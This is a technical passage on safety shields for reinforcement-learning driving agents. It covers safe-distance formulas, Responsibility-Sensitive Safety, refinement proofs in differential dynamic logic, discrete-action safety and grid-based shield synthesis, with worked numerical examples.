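If both cars brake now, the rear car needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop, and the front car needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres if it brakes as hard as it can. The gap shrinks by 15 metres, and more than 5 metres must remain to allow for the length of the cars. Full braking is therefore enough only if the initial gap is more than 20 metres.

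The calculation assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can from this moment on. This is the worst case for the rear car, because any other behaviour would leave the front car at least as far ahead at every later moment.

Two cars can collide before reaching their stopping positions, so comparing those positions is not always enough. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff prove that this happens exactly when the rear car is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner than the front car, and the gap is too small. Suppose the rear car brakes from 30 m/s at 8 m/s², and the front car from 20 m/s at 4 m/s². They need 56.25 and 50 metres to stop, so with 10 metres between their bumpers, the rear car's stopping position is 3.75 metres behind the front car's. But the rear car hits the front car after about 1.4 seconds, when both are still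 moving.

This cannot happen in the worst case that Prebet and colleagues consider, because the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear car. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at standstill, so checking those two moments is enough.

### From a proposed acceleration to a required gap

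When the rear car proposes an acceleration $a$, it commits itself for up to $T$ seconds. Its stopping position then depends on what it can do in that time, and Prebet and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Proposed acceleration | Stopping position of the rear car |
|---|---|
| Braking at rate $b$ or harder | $x_r + \dfrac{v_r^2}{2b}$ |
| Gentler braking that stops the car within $T$ seconds | $x_r - \dfrac{v_r^2}{2a}$ |
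| Anything else | $x_r + \dfrac{v_r^2}{2b} + \left(1 + \dfrac{a}{b}\right)\left(v_r T + \tfrac{1}{2} a T^2\right)$ |

The acceleration is safe if the cars are at least $L$ apart now and the rear car would stop more than $L$ behind the front car's stopping position, $x_f + v_f^2/2B$.

The formula uses the guaranteed braking rate $b$ even when the car is braking harder, because brakes that deliver 7 m/s² now may deliver only 5 m/s² at the next decision.

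Gentle braking stops the car within the period only at low speed. A car at 3 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops after 0.75 seconds and 1.125 metres. Under the formula in the last row, the car would reverse for the remaining quarter of a second, so the calculated distance would be 1.0 metres, which is slightly too short.

For all other accelerations, the car has to drive for up to $T$ seconds before it can brake properly. The correction term in the last row is the distance its stopping position moves forward in that time. As for the train, the stopping position moves at the rate $v(1 + a/b)$, so the term equals the distance the car covers before its next decision, multiplied by $1 + a/b$. A car that holds its speed moves its stopping position forward by the distance it drives, while one that accelerates at rate $b$ moves it twice as far as it drives, because it must also lose the speed it has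 gained.

With the illustrative constants, an acceleration $a$ between $-5$ and 5 m/s² requires a gap of

$$g > 20 + \left(\frac{a}{5} + 1\right)\left(\frac{a}{2} + 20\right) \text{ metres}.$$

The required gap grows with $a$, so the safe accelerations form a single range, from the hardest braking up to a limit. At a gap of 50 metres, the limit is the positive solution of $a^2 + 45a - 100 = 0$, about 2.12 m/s². At 40 metres the car must slow down at least a little, and at 30 metres it must brake at more than 2.34 m/s².

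An acceleration of 2 m/s² at a gap of 50 metres should therefore be just safe, and the equations of motion confirm it. In one second the rear car covers $20 + 1 = 21$ metres and reaches 22 m/s. Braking from that speed takes $22^2/10 = 48.4$ metres, so it stops 69.4 metres from where it started. The front car brakes as hard as it can and stops after 25 metres, 75 metres from the rear car's starting point. The cars' centres end up 5.6 metres apart, leaving 0.6 metres between the bumpers.

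The formula is slightly too strict near a speed limit because it does not account for the car no longer accelerating once it reaches the limit. If the limit were 22 m/s, a car accelerating at 5 m/s² would reach it after 0.4 seconds and then hold its speed. It would need a gap of 50 metres, but the formula requires 65. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues partly correct this by setting the maximum acceleration to zero for a car already at its top speed. They accept the stricter value for a car that would reach its top speed during the period.

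### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Much of the car industry knows this reasoning from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted to define mathematically the legal duty to drive with reasonable care. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident, though it may still be in one, because it can't avoid being hit when other cars hem it in.

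For a car following another, RSS defines the minimum safe distance from bumper to bumper as

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r \rho + \tfrac{1}{2} A \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho A)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the response time and $A$ the highest acceleration of the rear car. The rear car is assumed to accelerate as hard as it can until it responds, and then to brake at rate $b$. With $\rho = T = 1$ second and $A = 5$ m/s², the distance is $20 + 2.5 + 62.5 - 25 = 60$ metres, or 65 metres between centres. The condition of Prebet and colleagues requires the same gap for $a = 5$ m/s². In their conference slides, Prebet and colleagues call their own controller "RSS-like".

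*Adaptive Cruise Control* (Loos, Platzer and Nistor, 2011) proved an algebraically equivalent condition before RSS, for any number of cars on a motorway. The car behind may do anything when the condition holds. Otherwise, it may only brake or, if it has already stopped, stand still. Without the option to stand still, no time could pass in the model once a car had stopped, because a car that kept braking would have to roll backwards.

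Both conditions are all-or-nothing, which makes them less suitable for a shield. At a gap of 50 metres, the illustrative car is too close by the RSS formula, so it must start braking after its response time even though holding its speed would be safe. The condition of Prebet and colleagues uses the acceleration the agent proposes, so it blocks only accelerations of about 2.12 m/s² and above.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) proves that the RSS distance is the smallest safe distance. If the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour ends in a crash. The proof is for a rule that permits every acceleration for a whole response time, so it does not rule out a more permissive envelope with a separate condition for each acceleration. Kabra and colleagues show that a most permissive envelope exists for every game in their extension of dL, where the controller plays against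 its environment. Their algorithm may produce a smaller envelope, because they also want a controller to be able to check quickly whether an action lies inside it.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes each RSS rule as a condition, such as a minimum distance, and a required "proper response". When the condition holds, the response is guaranteed to avoid a collision. For a shield, the condition defines the safe region and the response is the fallback action.

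The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the choice of constants. The proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than $B$. A higher $B$ covers harder braking but requires a larger gap. As $B$ grows without limit, the required gap approaches the one needed behind a stationary car, which in the example would raise the gap at 20 m/s from 40 to 65 metres. The rear car cannot measure the brakes of the car in front, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such values because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

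RSS also differs from the model of Prebet and colleagues in what it requires of a car with another behind it. Prebet and colleagues prove a mirror-image condition for this case, in which the front car accelerates to escape. RSS leaves the responsibility with the car behind. If the front car also had to speed up, a car in the middle of a queue might have to accelerate and brake at once. RSS avoids this conflict, so a car can calculate its highest safe acceleration for each neighbour separately and use the lowest. RSS is the better rule for dense traffic because the two-car proof does not cover a car with neighbours on both sides.

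### Why the guarantee has no time limit

A shield that instead simulated only the next few seconds could miss a crash that happens just after the simulation ends. Suppose the proposed action in the example is for the rear car to accelerate at 5 m/s² at a gap of 50 metres. Even if the front car brakes at its hardest from the start and the rear car brakes after one second, their centres are still 12.5 metres apart after three seconds. A three-second simulation would find no collision, so the shield would allow the acceleration. But by then the front car has stopped and the rear car is still travelling at 15 m/s, and it crashes about half a second later at roughly 12 m/s.

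Looking further ahead would catch this crash, but any fixed horizon can miss a later one. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for tools that compute reachable sets, meaning all the states a system might get into, because these tools can only cover a finite stretch of time. The remedy is to check, for a suitable set of states, that every permitted control keeps the system safe throughout one control period and returns it to the set at the end. The same argument then applies to every later period. Hellwig and colleagues call such a set a robust control invariant set, and they also require that the system can physically carry out every permitted control.

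For the car, the set consists of all states from which full braking is enough. In the earlier example, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² from a gap of 50 metres, and here the front car again brakes at its hardest. After one second the rear car has covered 21 metres and the front car 16, so the gap is 45 metres. Their speeds are 22 and 12 m/s, and they need 48.4 and 9 metres to stop. Full braking now requires a gap of more than $48.4 - 9 + 5 = 44.4$ metres, so the state is still in the set, with the same 0.6 metres to spare as before. The rear car still has safe actions, but they are limited to braking at more than about 4.85 m/s². If the front car had held its speed, the rear car would have much more room.

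The next decision may come before $T$ seconds have passed, and the front car may change its acceleration in the meantime. Prebet and colleagues therefore use an invariant that holds at every moment. It is the condition for the chosen acceleration, with $T$ replaced by the time left until the next decision is due. As that time runs out, the correction term shrinks to zero, leaving the condition for full braking. Each safe decision thus ends in a state where the fallback is still safe, so the cars stay apart however long they drive, provided the real brakes and reaction times stay within the limits set by the constants.

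The derivation is short because a braking car's stopping position has a simple formula. Systems with many interacting variables often have no such formula, so Hellwig and colleagues use a fast numerical program to compute a candidate set and envelope, then prove in dL that both meet the conditions for one period.

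## Turning safe continuous controls into safe discrete actions

Many agents pick an action from a short list, such as brake, idle and accelerate, rather than choosing an acceleration. Other software or the car's hardware then turns that action into a control. The shield therefore has to translate the range of safe accelerations into a list of safe actions. In the dissertation *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) points out that safety checks during the drive become much simpler when one discrete action stands for many continuous controls. With a short list, the shield can test every action in turn.

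### The rule

A discrete action is safe in a state if every continuous control that it can produce there, held until the next decision, is safe. Let $C(s)$ be the set of safe continuous controls in state $s$, and $K(s,d)$ the set of controls that the discrete action $d$ can produce there. The safe-action policy is then

$$\sigma(s) = \{\, d : K(s,d) \subseteq C(s) \,\}.$$

How hard it is to determine $K(s,d)$ depends on what the action means. Idling means a single acceleration value, 0, so the shield evaluates the safety formula once.

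The discrete action "brake" covers a range of decelerations. The rear car can brake at 5 m/s² or more, for example up to 8 m/s², but the agent can't choose the exact value, so the action is safe only if every value in the range is safe. For the car, the shield only has to check the highest acceleration in the range (−5 m/s² when braking), because a higher acceleration never needs a smaller gap.

Some actions instead set a target for a lower-level controller, as when a driver changes a cruise control's set speed. The acceleration then depends on both the current speed and the target, and it changes during the control period. The designer has to model the lower-level controller before the shield can apply the rule.

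### The gaps for brake, idle and accelerate

In the running example, both cars travel at 20 m/s and the rear car decides once per second. An acceleration $a$ between −5 and 5 m/s² requires a gap of more than $20 + (a/5 + 1)(a/2 + 20)$ metres between the cars' centres. This gives one threshold per action:

| Action | Acceleration | Calculation | The gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −5 m/s² or harder braking | $20 + 0 \times 17.5$ | 20 m |
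| Idle | 0 | $20 + 1 \times 20$ | 40 m |
| Accelerate | 5 m/s² | $20 + 2 \times 22.5$ | 65 m |

Above 65 metres the shield allows all three actions. Between 40 and 65 metres it allows braking and idling, and between 20 and 40 metres only braking. At 20 metres or less the car is outside the safe region. The thresholds change with the speeds, so the shield recalculates them at every decision. If the front car were travelling at 15 m/s instead of 20, its stopping distance would be about 11 metres shorter, and all three thresholds would rise by that amount.

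At a gap of 50 metres, accelerating at 2 m/s² would be safe, but the list of actions has nothing between 0 and 5 m/s². The shield therefore blocks acceleration, and the agent can only hold its speed or brake. This makes the car slower but no less safe.

A designer can avoid the loss by redefining the action. If "accelerate" means "accelerate as hard as is safe, up to 5 m/s²", the car's software chooses a value just below the limit of 2.12 m/s² at this gap, so the action is safe. This works because the software controls the engine, but it would not work for a range that comes from uncertainty about the hardware, such as the exact force of the brakes.

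### Finer actions and shorter control periods

Adding certain accelerations to the list can also help. The simulator that Prebet and colleagues used, highway-env, can divide the range from −5 to 5 m/s² into evenly spaced actions. The default is three, according to the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, a page of the simulator's documentation. Five actions would add −2.5 and 2.5 m/s², but 2.5 m/s² needs a gap of 51.9 metres, so the change would not help the agent at 50 metres. Seven actions would include 1.67 m/s², which needs only 47.8 metres. Four actions would be −5, −1.67, 1.67 and 5 m/s², with no idle action.

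A shorter control period lowers the thresholds themselves, because the car can start braking sooner:

| Control period | Idle | 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 40 m | 49.4 m | 65 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 30 m | 34.4 m | 41.3 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 22 m | 22.8 m | 24.1 m |

With a period of half a second, the car may accelerate fully at 50 metres, even with only three actions. As the period shrinks towards zero, all the thresholds approach the 20 metres needed for full braking, and a finer list of actions helps less and less.

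However, the sensors and the shield have to keep up with the shorter period. The ride can also become rough, because a car that decides ten times per second may accelerate fully until it is close to the boundary and then have to brake fully a tenth of a second later. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) addresses such rapid switching for an aircraft whose actions are pairs of control values on a grid. The agent first looks for a safe action at most one grid step from its previous one. This preference affects only which action the aircraft performs, and the agent still considers all the safe actions of the next state when it updates its value estimates.

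### Why the list must contain a fallback action

Shortening the list of controls can leave no safe option. For city driving, Krasowski uses seven accelerations: 0, ±1, ±2 and ±4 m/s². In the running example, braking at 4 m/s² requires a gap of 23.6 metres. With a gap of 22 metres, full braking at 5 m/s² would still prevent a crash, but none of the seven accelerations would pass the test.

An action that the shield approved could put the agent in such a situation. Suppose the agent idles at a gap of 40.5 metres, just above the threshold, and the front car brakes as hard as it can. One second later, the gap is 36.5 metres and the front car has slowed to 12 m/s. Full braking requires 36 metres, so it still works, but braking at 4 m/s² requires 39.6. The shield approved idling because the safety formula assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s² afterwards, so the approval guarantees safety only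 if the list includes that action.

Including full braking in the list of actions avoids this problem. The safe region is then the same as for continuous controls, and the only loss is that the agent has fewer actions to choose from within it.

A designer who wants to leave out full braking must rederive the formula with a lower braking rate. With a guaranteed braking rate of 4 m/s², the rear car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the smallest safe gap rises from 20 to 30 metres. Krasowski instead adds a separate fail-safe action to the list.

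### From three network outputs to a proved controller

Prebet and colleagues proved their safety formula for a controller that chooses any acceleration. Their agent is a neural network with three outputs, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and the largest output determines the action. To extend the guarantee to such an agent, Prebet and colleagues write a second controller in dL. It starts by giving the three outputs arbitrary values, so the proof covers every possible network. It then sets the acceleration as follows, where $b$ and $B$ are the guaranteed and the maximum braking rates:

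| Outputs | Action | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| $y_1 \ge y_2$ and $y_1 \ge y_3$ | Brake | Any value from $-B$ to $-b$ |
| $y_2 > y_1$ and $y_2 \ge y_3$ | Idle | 0 |
| $y_3 > y_1$ and $y_3 > y_2$ | Accelerate | Any value from the guaranteed to the maximum acceleration |

If two outputs tie for the largest, the car takes the slower action. Finally, the controller tests the acceleration. For a car following another, the run continues only if the acceleration satisfies the safety formula or brakes the car at least as hard as the guaranteed braking.

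Prebet and colleagues could have proved this controller safe from scratch, but they used refinement instead. A program $\alpha$ refines a program $\beta$, written $\alpha \le \beta$, if every state that $\alpha$ can reach is also one that $\beta$ can reach. If $\beta$ can never reach a collision, neither can $\alpha$. Their lemma states that the model with the three-action controller refines the model with the continuous one:

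$$\text{model}(\text{ctrl}_{NN}) \;\le\; \left(y_1 := *;\; y_2 := *;\; y_3 := *;\; \text{model}(\text{ctrl}_e)\right).$$

Here $\text{ctrl}_{NN}$ is the controller with three actions and $\text{ctrl}_e$ is the continuous one. The three assignments on the right are needed only because the continuous controller never changes the outputs. Without these assignments, the two models would end in states that differ in $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, even when the cars moved identically.

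The lemma holds because the continuous controller can copy every permitted choice the network makes. When the network idles at a gap of 50 metres, the continuous controller can choose an acceleration of 0, which passes the same test. When the network brakes, the continuous controller can choose the same braking force, even if the safety formula is false, because braking is its fallback. When the network selects acceleration at 50 metres, the test fails and the run ends, so the continuous controller has no choice to copy.

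Refinement saves most of the work of a second safety proof. The proof for the continuous controller needed an invariant and an analysis of the cars' motion. The motion is the same in both models, so the proof of the lemma only has to compare the two controllers. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks this proof. A designer who replaced the three actions with seven could keep the original safety proof and redo only the comparison.

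Refinement alone would also hold for a controller that failed its own test in every state, but here the brake action always passes.

Prebet and colleagues use the new controller to derive the conditions that the shield evaluates while the car drives, and they list these conditions by action in their conference slides. Braking is always allowed inside the safe region. Idling and accelerating must each satisfy the stopping-position formula for their own acceleration, which gives the thresholds of 40 and 65 metres in the running example.

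### When "brake" makes the car accelerate

The proof assumes that each action produces the acceleration specified for it in the model. Prebet and colleagues found that this assumption did not hold for the agents supplied with their case study. The written specification defined braking as a deceleration, but the agents used highway-env's DiscreteMetaAction mode, in which the actions SLOWER and FASTER change a target speed. Farama Foundation gives this mode as the default for the highway task.

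In this mode, a simple controller sets the acceleration to the difference between the target speed and the current speed, divided by 0.6 seconds, as Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* shows. Prebet and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 20 m/s. "Braking" lowers the target to 15 m/s, which is still above the car's speed, so the car accelerates. The controller's formula gives an initial acceleration of 8.3 m/s². A shield that used this action as its fallback would accelerate the car towards the one in front just when it most needed to slow down. Conversely, FASTER slows the car if the new target is still below its current speed.

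In the source code as of August 2026, SLOWER computes the new target from the car's current speed instead of its old target. The default list of targets contains only 20, 25 and 30 m/s, so the car at 10 m/s gets a target of 20 and still accelerates. If the list contained every multiple of 5 m/s, that car would get a target of 5 and slow down. A car travelling at 20 m/s, as in the running example, also gets a target of 20 and holds its speed. It has no way to brake, and at any gap between 20 and 40 metres it has no safe action. Idling is unreliable too, because it leaves the old target in place, so a car that is partway from 20 to 25 m/s will keep accelerating.

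A shield can still handle such actions if it models the lower-level controller. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the action FASTER sets a target of 25 m/s. The car's acceleration starts at 8.3 m/s² and falls as it approaches the target. A cautious shield can assume the car accelerates at 8.3 m/s² for the whole second, which gives a required gap of 84.4 metres. Solving the controller's equation gives a smaller gap. The speed after $t$ seconds is $25 - 5e^{-t/0.6}$, so in one second the car covers 22.6 metres and reaches 24.1 m/s. It then needs 57.9 metres to stop, and the required gap is 60.4 metres.

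Prebet and colleagues changed the agent by training new networks in the mode where each action is an acceleration, though they note that they could have built a different model instead. They justify their choice by the written specification, but many simulators have no such document. Without one, it is unclear whether the model or the simulator is wrong when the two disagree.

The simpler mode can also be misconfigured. Its acceleration range takes two numbers, a minimum and a maximum. If a user enters the list −5, 0, 5, the simulator uses only the first two numbers and produces the accelerations −5, −2.5 and 0. The agent's "accelerate" action then holds the speed, and its "idle" action brakes. This mistake doesn't make the car less safe, because both actions produce lower accelerations than the shield assumes, but the car can never speed up. An engineer should therefore measure the acceleration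 that each action produces at several speeds before relying on a proof.

### Checking whole manoeuvres

An action such as "change to the left lane" involves steering and several other cars, so a simple formula for the gap is not enough. The shield can instead compute a reachable set for each manoeuvre, covering everywhere the vehicles might be at each moment. It computes these sets while the car drives, and only for the current situation.

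Krasowski's dissertation includes a shield of this type for highways, developed with Wang and Althoff. The agent can keep its lane or change to the left or right. For each action, a planner generates trajectories with different durations and final speeds and discards those the car can't physically drive. Another program predicts all the areas that the surrounding vehicles could occupy, given their physical limits and rules such as the ban on reversing on a highway. The shield then appends full braking to the end of the planned trajectory to check that the car could still stop safely after the manoeuvre, though the car never carries out this braking. An action is safe if the car's path stays clear of the predicted areas at every moment. If no action is safe, an adaptive cruise controller with its own safety proof takes over.

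The planner chooses the trajectory, so only that trajectory has to be safe. Because the other vehicles' behavior is uncertain, the shield has to account for everything they might do.

On recorded traffic from German highways, the shielded agents caused no collisions, but they reached their goal in only 75 to 88 percent of the test scenarios, compared with 95 to 97 percent for unshielded agents. A training step took 5.46 seconds on average with the shield and 0.112 seconds without it, mainly because the shield plans and checks a trajectory for every action, not just the chosen one. The shielded agents needed a third as many steps, so their training took about 16 times as long in total.

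For city driving, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff combined three lane choices, three directions at the next junction and seven accelerations into 63 actions. The agent chooses an action every 0.4 seconds. The shield attaches to each action a fail-safe manoeuvre that either brakes the car to a standstill or drives it out of the junction before braking. It allows an action only if the whole trajectory, including this manoeuvre, is safe. If it allows no new action at the next decision, the car carries out the previous action's fail-safe manoeuvre, which the shield has already checked. This gives the car a fallback without requiring a formula for the safe region.

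This shield was very restrictive. At three German junctions, the agent reached its goal in 25 to 30 percent of the test scenarios, compared with 44 to 75 percent without the shield. Most of the loss came from the junction rule, which forbids the car to enter any area that another vehicle could reach in the meantime, regardless of who has right of way. With only the distance and lane-change checks, the agent reached its goal more often than the unshielded agent at two of the three junctions, but it still caused some collisions. A model that included right-of-way rules could allow more actions, but its guarantee would fail if another driver ignored them.

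### Choosing among the remaining safe actions

When the shield rejects the agent's action, several safe ones often remain. Prebet and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a replacement. The first always uses a fixed fallback, full braking, and the second takes the safe action to which the network gives the highest probability. In ordinary simulated traffic, the first earned an average reward of 16.72 and the second 17.63, the same as the unshielded network. The car idled in 6.3 percent of time steps with the second method and never with the first. The network apparently almost always gave braking or accelerating the highest probability, so idling became useful only when the shield blocked accelerating. When the front car made emergency stops, both methods earned the same reward.

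A fixed fallback has the advantage of speed. Krasowski and colleagues note that it may be the only feasible option when the shield has too little time to compute all the safe actions. *SanDRA* (2025), in which a language model makes driving decisions, compromises by checking a ranked list of actions one at a time with reachability analysis and stopping at the first safe one. Meanwhile, it computes a fail-safe manoeuvre in case none passes.

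With Q-learning, the shield can instead pick the safe action with the highest estimated value, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. However, if the agent learned these values in an environment where the shield didn't have to intervene, the action with the highest value may lead straight back to the same obstacle.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this for Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of its environment and practises in that model. The shield checks whether the agent's policy stays safe over the next $N$ steps. If it doesn't, the program copies the values of nearby states and simulates moves from those states, replacing every unsafe move with a safe one. It then updates the copied values with the results and uses them to pick an action.

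Jin and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In one, they placed a wall across the route the agent had learned. When its fallback was always to stop, the agent stood in front of the wall forever. Without any look-ahead ($N = 0$), it moved in a loop. With $N = 1$, it found a way around the wall and needed on average 6 percent more steps than the shortest path. Increasing the look-ahead to $N = 2$ reduced this to 5 percent but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

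In another grid world, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third time step. The fixed fallback did best because the agent waited at the gate and went through as soon as it opened. If the gate had stayed closed much longer, another route would have been better. The look-ahead assumes that obstacles stay where they are, so it may choose poor actions around moving cars, but the shield still checks every action for safety before the agent performs it.

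## Shields computed on a grid of states

Designers may be unable to derive a formula for the safe region of some systems, such as a ball that loses a random share of its speed at every bounce. They can instead divide the continuous state space into finitely many cells and run the backward algorithm for finite models on the cells.

### From cells to a shield

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, compute such a shield in four steps:

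1. The designer gives each state variable a range and divides it into equal intervals. One interval from each variable makes a cell, which is a box of states.
2. For each cell $C$ and action $a$, a program finds every cell $C'$ that the action can lead to. This means that $a$ can take the system from some state in $C$ to some state in $C'$ within one control period.
3. The program solves the resulting game with the backward algorithm, treating every cell that contains an unsafe state as unsafe.
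4. At run time, the shield finds the cell $[s]$ that contains the current state $s$ and looks up its safe actions, so $\sigma(s) = \nu([s])$, where $\nu$ is the table for the cells.

If step 2 finds every successor, the shield is safe for the original system, because every real step then corresponds to a step in the game.

### Why an action must be safe from every point of a cell

The table has one entry per cell, so an entry can list an action only if that action is safe from every state in the cell. Suppose the designer of the car's shield divides the gap into intervals of 5 metres and both speeds into intervals of 2 m/s. When both cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 50 metres, idling is safe because it requires only 40 metres. But the same cell contains states with the same gap in which the rear car travels at almost 22 m/s and the front car at 20. Idling then requires about 50.4 metres,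 so the shield blocks it in the whole cell.

The error also grows from step to step. If both cars in this cell hold their speeds, the gap can shrink by at most 2 metres in a second, for example from 50 to 48.1. The new gap falls in the interval from 45 to 50 metres, so the game now treats a gap of 45 as possible. A second later the gap could be 43.1, which is in the next interval down. On the grid, the gap can therefore shrink by 5 metres every second, although the real cars never approach each other that fast. Because the game counts these impossible sequences as threats, it marks some safe cells as dangerous.

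With coarse cells, this can continue until no safe region is left. In one test by Brorholt and colleagues, a car had to follow another as closely as possible. With a grid of about 190,000 cells, their method classified the starting state as dangerous. Halving the intervals of all three variables gave about 1.5 million cells and a usable shield. That shield is valid only for the accelerations and control period in the model, whereas the formula of Prebet and colleagues works for any values of its constants.

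### How the number of cells grows

A grid with 100 intervals per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables, 100 million for four and a trillion for six, which is far more than the billions of states that current methods can handle. With six variables, halving the width of every interval multiplies the number of cells by 64.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) reached this limit with a line of cars that each choose an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² once per second. With three cars, the state has five variables (three speeds and two gaps). They stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 percent complete. When they lowered the largest permitted gap from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes. Computing separate shields for the followers took 3 seconds.

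The separate shield of each car assumes that the car behind never hits that car. This assumption is needed because in this model two cars that touch are damaged and stop, so a car hit from behind can no longer avoid the car in front. The shield of the car behind guarantees that the assumption holds. The argument is not circular, because the last car has no car behind it and needs no such assumption. The shield of each follower uses only three variables: the follower's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. All nine followers in a line of ten cars used the same shield, which took 6.5 seconds to compute for gaps of up to 200 metres. However, separate shields may block actions that would be safe if the cars coordinated.

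### Sampled and over-approximated successors

Finding the successors of a cell is the hardest step, because the cell contains infinitely many states. One option is to compute a set that is certain to contain all successors with a reachability tool. The set may also contain states that the system cannot reach, which makes the shield stricter but keeps it safe.

Brorholt and colleagues use sampling instead. They place $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, simulate the system from every point for one control period and record the cells where the simulations end. With four points per variable, each action takes 16 simulations for a cell with two variables and 4,096 for one with six. For random effects, they either sample the random value as an additional variable or use its worst case, such as the greatest possible loss of speed at a bounce. The samples may miss a cell the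 system can reach, in which case the shield may allow an unsafe action. The safety theorem therefore no longer applies, and they estimate safety by testing.

Their main test system is a bouncing ball. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only when it is at least 4 metres up. The shield must stop the ball from coming to rest. To test each sampled shield, Brorholt and colleagues ran an agent that proposed random actions for up to a million runs. They compared sampling with the reachability tool JuliaReach:

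| Cells | How successors were found | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 2 points per variable | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 900,000 | 4 points per variable | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 3.6 million | 4 points per variable | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state classified as dangerous |
| 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

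The sampled shield took less than one percent of the time that JuliaReach needed for a proved one, and the two shields largely agreed.

The other systems included the car-following task, a converter that must turn 10 volts into 15 to within half a volt, and a pump that must keep the oil level in a tank within limits. On sufficiently fine grids, computing a shield took 13 to 36 minutes for the car and 30 minutes to five and a half hours for the pump. No test run with these shields was unsafe. With 99 percent confidence, at least 99.9995 percent of runs are safe.

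This bound still permits five unsafe runs in a million, and it applies only to the agent in the test. Brorholt and colleagues chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to act safely and would then barely test the shield. But a trained agent might also return repeatedly to a state where the shield is wrong if the reward there is high, so it would be prudent to repeat the test with the agent that will be used. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also learn from samples but prove a confidence level for their shield.

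Using too few samples can also hide that a grid is too coarse. On the coarsest grid for the voltage converter, sampling two points per variable gave a shield that passed every test. With three or four points, the program found more successors and classified the starting state as dangerous.

The car-following task also shows the advantage of training with the shield. An agent trained with it had an average cost of 6,912, where a lower cost means following more closely. An agent that received its shield only after training had an average cost of 11,371 when the shield picked replacement actions at random, and 10,768 when it picked them to minimise cost. This agent had learned to rely on actions that the shield blocked.

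### Choosing coordinates that fit the motion

Box-shaped cells are a poor fit for systems that move along curves. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a point that circles a round obstacle. Every orbit outside the obstacle is safe. But on a grid of 16 square cells, every cell contains a state whose orbit leads into a dangerous cell, so no safe cell remains. If the variables are instead the angle and the distance from the centre, the distance never changes, so the cell edges run along the orbits and only the cells that touch the obstacle are unsafe.

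To find successors in the new coordinates, the program converts a state back to the original ones, simulates one control period and converts the result. If $f$ is the conversion and $\delta$ gives the possible next states in the original coordinates, the possible next states from $t$ are

$$\delta_{\text{new}}(t,a) = f\big(\delta(f^{-1}(t),a)\big).$$

When several original states share the same new coordinates, the program has to follow all of them. If it finds all successors, the guarantee also holds for the original system.

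| System | New variables | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 → 27,300 | 161 s → 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 → 400 | 0.5 s → 0.2 s |

The ball's energy, $9.81p + v^2/2$ for a mass of 1 kg at height $p$ and velocity $v$, stays constant while the ball is in the air. If the second variable is height, every cell becomes unsafe, because energy and height do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

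For the pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful constant quantity. A 20 by 20 grid in the original coordinates left no safe cell, so they stopped the algorithm after three rounds, when the rough shape of the safe region was still visible. They fitted a cubic curve through the middle of that region and measured the angular velocity relative to the curve. In these new coordinates, a grid of 400 cells was enough to compute a shield.

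A better grid also helped the agent. The satellite's return was 1.50 with the shield in the new coordinates, 1.12 without a shield, and 0.79 with the shield in the original coordinates. The original shield had blocked a large safe area around the central obstacle.

For the car, a natural new variable would be the distance between the two stopping positions, $g - v_r^2/2b + v_f^2/2B$. Full braking is enough whenever this distance exceeds 5 metres, whatever the speeds, so the boundary of the safe region could lie exactly along the edges of cells. But a designer who knows this quantity hardly needs a grid. The approach is more useful when only part of the motion has a simple description, such as the ball's flight between its random bounces.

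### Merging cells into a smaller table

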